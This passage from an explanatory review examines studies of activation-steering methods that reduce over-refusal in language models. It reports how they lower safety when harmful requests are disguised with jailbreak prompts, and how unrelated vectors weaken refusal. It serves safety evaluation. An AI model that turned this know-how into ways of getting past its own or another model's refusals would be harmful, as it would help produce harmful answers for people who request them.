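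Political questions are probably an easier case than borderline prompts, because most of them don't resemble requests for help with a crime. Even so, García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable for this set, since some of its questions could amount to incitement. The 80B model's refusal rate of 23.8% is below that range, so it may now answer some questions that it should refuse.

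## A test of five steering methods under adversarial prompts

After the political steering, the 80B model still refused 99% of JailbreakBench prompts, but those prompts state their harmful aim outright. Most safety results for steering have the same limitation. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on adversarial prompts as well, and every method made all four of their models less safe. The five included Wang and colleagues' partial orthogonalisation, which removes the true-refusal direction from the false-refusal vector before ablating that vector.

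### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method has efficacy if it changes the behaviour it targets, which here means refusals of borderline prompts. It has specificity if it changes nothing else. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three questions:

- General specificity: does the model keep its fluency and its ability on unrelated tasks?
- Control specificity: does it still refuse plain harmful requests?
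- Robust specificity: does it still refuse harmful requests when someone disguises them?

The study reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering and its evaluation. By its count, eight checked general ability, two checked a closely related behaviour such as true refusal, and none checked whether that behaviour held up under adversarial prompts. The count is slightly unfair to Wang and colleagues, who did measure MMLU accuracy. It also leaves out AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, whose original papers include tests on adversarial prompts.

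### The methods and the test

Goyal and Daumé fitted the vectors on 256 examples and tuned them on another 100. They took the borderline prompts from PHTest, the harmful ones from JailbreakBench and the ordinary ones from Alpaca. For four of the methods, the positive examples pair borderline and ordinary prompts with helpful replies, and the negative examples pair borderline prompts with refusals.

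The difference in means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. The linear probe is a classifier trained to separate the two groups, and its weights serve as the vector. The supervised vector w comes from training on the replies themselves. With y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of a helpful reply, the training looks for the w that maximises

Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens, h + w)

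so that adding w to the activation h makes the helpful replies as likely as possible. All three methods then add a fixed multiple of their vector to every prompt's activation.

Rank-1 representation fine-tuning combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector, and its steering strength varies with the prompt. It computes the dot product of a vector w with each activation vector, averages the k largest positive results and adds w multiplied by that average. For example, if the dot products are 5, 3, 2 and −1 and k = 2, it adds 4w. Partial orthogonalisation is the only one of the five methods that ablates a direction instead of adding one.

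Each method acts at a single layer and token position, chosen from all layers and the last five positions. The version of partial orthogonalisation that Wang and colleagues write into the weights instead acts at every layer. Goyal and Daumé don't state their value of λ, so it is unclear how much of the overlap with true refusal they removed.

They ran the other four methods with and without a constraint meant to protect true refusals. The constraint adds harmful prompts paired with refusals to the positive examples. In both cases, they picked the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance on borderline prompts and compliance on plain harmful ones. This tuning optimized control specificity directly and didn't use adversarial prompts, so good results on plain requests are less surprising.

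For the adversarial test, Goyal and Daumé combined 25 attack prompts with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 cases. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard 2, so a harmless but useless reply counts as safe. JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests, and the fitting and tuning also drew on it. Unless Goyal and Daumé had additional requests, some of the test requests had already been used to fit or tune the methods. This overlap could inflate the results on plain requests, but it can't explain a drop in safety on disguised ones.

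### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The first row of the table gives the unsteered model's results, in percent except for perplexity. The other rows give the change, in percentage points, after steering with the constraint in place. Goyal and Daumé report fluency as a negative number, apparently perplexity with its sign reversed. The table uses positive perplexity, so an increase means worse fluency.

| Method | PHTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity | Safety, plain harmful | Safety, adversarial |
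|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 43 | 55 | 45 | 3.84 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference in means | +8 | +15 | −7 | +5 | +0.04 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | 0 | +2 | +0.40 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −21 | −8 | +3 | +0.57 | +1 | −19 |
| Rank-1 fine-tuning | +5 | +5 | +3 | +6 | +0.07 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −1 | +2 | +0.17 | −3 | −25 |

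Partial orthogonalisation had by far the largest gain on OR-Bench-Hard and reduced safety on plain harmful requests by only 3 points. On adversarial prompts, however, it reduced safety from 55% to 30%.

Goyal and Daumé describe the adversarial losses on this model as a drop of 35% to 55%. These figures are relative to the starting level of 55%, so the losses range from 19 percentage points (19/55 = 35%) to 30 (30/55 = 55%). The loss for partial orthogonalisation is 25 points, a relative drop of 45%.

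With equal numbers of borderline and plain harmful prompts, partial orthogonalisation would recover 19 answers on OR-Bench-Hard for each harmful answer it added. With adversarial harmful prompts, it would recover only 2.3, the linear probe about one, and the difference in means about 0.5. On PHTest, where there was less over-refusal to correct, partial orthogonalisation would add nearly three harmful answers for each answer it recovered.

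The 57-point gain on OR-Bench-Hard, from 43% to 100% compliance, calls for some caution. The model answered essentially every prompt in a collection that probably includes some harmful ones, yet it still refused 7% of PHTest, which supplied the borderline prompts for its vector. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, vector ablation raised the same model's compliance only from 57.3% to 76.6%. Goyal and Daumé count a reply as compliant if it lacks the style of a refusal, so unusual refusals or poor answers may have raised the figure. Widespread gibberish is unlikely, since perplexity on ordinary instructions barely rose.

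The supervised vector did not reliably reduce over-refusal. It raised compliance on PHTest by 4 points but lowered it on OR-Bench-Hard from 43% to 22%. It also lowered safety under attack by 19 points.

The adversarial losses are also less precise than they would be with 2,500 independent cases, because the cases share 25 attack prompts. Suppose that steering made 6 of the 25 prompts always succeed where they had always failed, and didn't affect the rest. The average loss would be 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 43. Real effects are probably spread more evenly, which would narrow the interval. There is little doubt that steering reduced safety, because safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method.

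General ability held up fairly well, although these tests would miss some damage. Goyal and Daumé report no significant change on this model, but a fall of 7 or 8 points on MMLU is more than chance would usually produce with the 500 questions they report using. The unsteered model also scored only 45% on GSM8K, compared with 74.6% in the *ALTSTEER* tests, so something other than mathematical ability was limiting its score.

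### The other three models

The next table lists each unsteered model's rate, then the range of percentage-point changes across the five methods, again with the constraint.

| Model | PHTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | Safety, plain harmful | Safety, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84; +4 to +10 | 52; −2 to +38 | 88; −3 to +5 | 60; −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68; +16 to +32 | 64; +2 to +31 | 95; −8 to +1 | 92; −15 to −8 |
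| Gemma-2-2B | 63; +9 to +18 | 35; +15 to +20 | 92; +4 in all | 60; −16 to −10 |

The results for Gemma show most clearly why the adversarial test matters. All five methods made the model 4 points safer on plain harmful requests but 10 to 16 points less safe under adversarial prompts. Someone who tested only the plain requests would have concluded that steering improved its safety.

The supervised vector in Qwen had the smallest adversarial loss in the study, 5 points, but this isn't a success because the vector badly damaged the model. Accuracy fell from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K, and perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16. A model this damaged may produce fewer harmful answers because it produces fewer coherent ones. The vector also failed to reduce over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard.

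The results for Llama-3.2-3B are better. Partial orthogonalisation raised compliance by 28 points on both borderline sets. It also raised safety by 1 point on plain requests but lowered it by 9 points on adversarial prompts. The steered model was still safe on 83% of adversarial prompts, a far higher share than the unsteered 8B model.

Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods with the largest gains tend to have the largest losses. Within a model, a method's gain on PHTest correlates with its loss under attack. The correlation is 0.9 or slightly higher in three models and about 0.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, though each is based on only five methods. The pattern does not hold across models, since Llama-3.2-3B had the largest gains on PHTest and the smallest average loss. The loss that accompanies a given reduction in over-refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

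Averaged over the four models, partial orthogonalisation gained the most on OR-Bench-Hard, 35 points, and lost 14 points on adversarial prompts. The difference in means, the linear probe and rank-1 fine-tuning gained 21 to 28 points and lost 16 to 19. Orthogonalisation therefore probably reduces the adversarial loss, but most of it remains.

### Why the constraint made little difference

Adding harmful prompts with refusals to the training examples, a possible way to protect safety, changed the average adversarial loss by less than 2 points for three of the four methods.

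An invented example suggests why, at least for the difference in means. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how close the model is to refusing, from 0 to 10, and the second measures how harmful the prompt appears. Answered borderline prompts are at (0, 2), answered ordinary prompts at (0, 0) and refused borderline prompts at (10, 2). Without the constraint, the positive mean is (0, 1) and the vector is (0, 1) − (10, 2) = (−10, −1). If an equal share of refused harmful prompts at (10, 6) is added to the positive examples, the positive mean becomes (3.3, 2.7) and the vector becomes (−6.7, 0.7).

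The second vector is weaker, but tuning can scale it by 1.5 to get (−10, 1), which pushes every prompt away from refusal as hard as the first vector does. The two vectors then differ only in their small second coordinate. Adding one fixed vector to all prompts can't move borderline prompts away from refusal and harmful ones toward it along the same coordinate.

The supervised vector is the exception. Goyal and Daumé write that the results without the constraint are similar, but this doesn't hold for that method:

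| Supervised vector, average of four models | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Change on OR-Bench-Hard | +29.5 points | −1.3 points |
| Change in safety, adversarial | −22.5 points | −12.3 points |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the constraint turned a 32-point gain on OR-Bench-Hard into a 21-point loss. This is probably because the method learns directly from the replies, so adding refusals to its training data favors a vector that makes refusals more likely. The method adds the same vector to every prompt, so it also increases refusals of harmless questions. The constraint roughly halved the adversarial loss, but only by removing the benefit of steering.

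### Where disguised prompts lie

To explain the losses, Goyal and Daumé compared activations at the last token in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted ordinary, borderline, harmful and disguised harmful prompts along the first two principal components. The disguised prompts lay much closer to the ordinary ones than the plain harmful prompts did. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

According to the paper, a disguise works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. Steering increases compliance when the model's activations fall in the harmless region, so it also increases compliance with disguised requests.

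The plot is only moderate evidence for this. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can be far apart in the other dimensions. The plot shows the directions of greatest variation, which may not be the ones that control refusal. Attack prompts add a lot of text to a request, so these directions may partly reflect prompt length or style. Distances measured in the full space would be stronger evidence, but Goyal and Daumé don't report any.

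What the plot means also depends on which token it uses. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, harmful prompts that a model answered still looked harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, but not at the last token of the chat template. If the plot uses the template's last token, it may show that the model is about to answer many of the disguised prompts, which the unsteered safety rate of 60% already implies. It wouldn't show that the model had failed to recognise the harm.

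A simpler explanation is that disguised harmful prompts still look harmful but are nearer the refusal threshold than plain ones. In the first section's example, the model refuses above a reading of 4.5. Suppose a disguise lowers a harmful prompt's reading from 7.2 to 5.5. The prompt is still closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one, and the model refuses it. Steering that lowers every reading by 1.5 moves the disguised prompt to 4.0, where the model answers, but leaves the plain one at 5.7, where the model still refuses. This would also explain why tests on plain requests miss the problem.

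Neither explanation fits the supervised vector in Llama-3.1-8B very well. With the constraint, that vector made the model refuse more of OR-Bench-Hard, so it didn't push the model towards compliance in general, yet safety under attack fell by 19 points. Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness in a task unrelated to harm, where they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy hardly changed when there was no document, but it fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% when the document was misleading and irrelevant. A vector fitted on one kind of input may behave unpredictably on other kinds, whatever its purpose.

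### Vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

Other studies confirm that a steering vector can weaken refusal even when it isn't designed to. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the activations of several model families and tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In the version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, this raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. Vectors for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, had a comparable effect. An earlier version reported 2% to 27% for random directions and rates 2 to 4 percentage points higher for harmless concepts, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

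One of the concepts that weakened refusal was "brand identity", which a developer might use to adjust a model's writing style. Korznikov and colleagues also found that a vector that made a model answer one harmful request often didn't make it answer others. A developer therefore can't establish that a vector is safe by checking what concept it represents or by testing it on a few requests.

These vectors were between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of the activations. Shifts that large change activations drastically, and smaller ones may do less damage. Still, the result suggests a control that Goyal and Daumé's study lacks, a random vector as long as each steering vector. If the random vector also reduced safety under attack, part of the loss would come from disturbing the model rather than from making it more compliant.

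In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited steering vectors for various traits in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with simple attacks. This was one of their most striking results and shouldn't be taken as typical. Across their tests, a vector's effect on safety correlated with its overlap with the refusal direction.

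That overlap is easy to compute and worth checking, but a low value doesn't guarantee safety. Safety under attack fell by 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B, and if Goyal and Daumé used full orthogonalisation, this happened even though the ablated vector had no component along the average refusal direction.

Steering for greater compliance has produced larger losses. *Steering Externalities* built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a compliant opening, and a second vector that made models write in JSON, a structured data format. It then tested the steered models on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, while its refusals of 100 ordinary prompts fell only from 2% to zero. The harm far outweighed the benefit, although the model had refused very few ordinary prompts to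 begin with. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection to safety, raised Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

Steering also raised the success rate of an automated attack against Llama-2-7B, from 77% to 88.75% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with the compliance vector, rising from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, but the researchers tried these on only 50 requests. The first increase is only five more harmful answers and could be chance.

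The researchers offer an explanation close to Goyal and Daumé's. In one plot, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side of a dividing line after compliance steering. But 58.2% crossed after JSON steering, which did less harm, so crossing the line poorly predicts whether the model will answer. The plot also uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances, so a straight line through the plot has no clear meaning in the original space.

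The other evidence is that steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the first few tokens of the reply, especially on harmful prompts, and much less after that. Refusals usually begin with a standard phrase, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue. This could account for the JSON result, since having to start with a bracket prevents the model from opening with an apology. It would also mean that a vector can weaken refusal without changing whether the model identifies a request as harmful.

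### Tuning on adversarial examples

One response is to include adversarial prompts when fitting the vector or choosing its strength. Goyal and Daumé doubt that the protection would extend to new kinds of attack. Their doubt is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

Adaptive methods have had mixed results. AdaSteer made Llama-3.1-8B more resistant to attacks but weakened Qwen2.5-7B's refusals even of plain harmful requests. ELS reduced both over-refusal and the success of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B after training on medical prompts, so reducing over-refusal doesn't always make a model easier to attack. Goyal and Daumé tested neither method, nor any with a separate gate, such as SCANS. Their results apply to vectors added or removed without first assessing the prompt. A gate could prevent the loss of resistance to attacks, but only if it detected disguised requests.

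Including plain harmful prompts in the data used to build a vector may help in some cases. *Steering Externalities* describes a preliminary version of its compliance vector built from both harmless and harmful prompts. Models steered with it resisted attacks better than with the original vector and kept the benefits on harmless prompts. Goyal and Daumé's constraint is a similar idea, but it hardly helped. The researchers built the two vectors differently. Also, improving on a very unsafe vector doesn't show that the steered model is as safe as the unsteered one.

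To find out whether tuning generalises, researchers would have to tune on some kinds of attack and test on others. Splitting one kind between tuning and testing would only show that the method had learned to handle that kind. The test should also include attacks that adapt to the steered model's replies. The paper on the compliance and JSON vectors recommends repeating such tests whenever a developer changes the vector, the layer or the strength.
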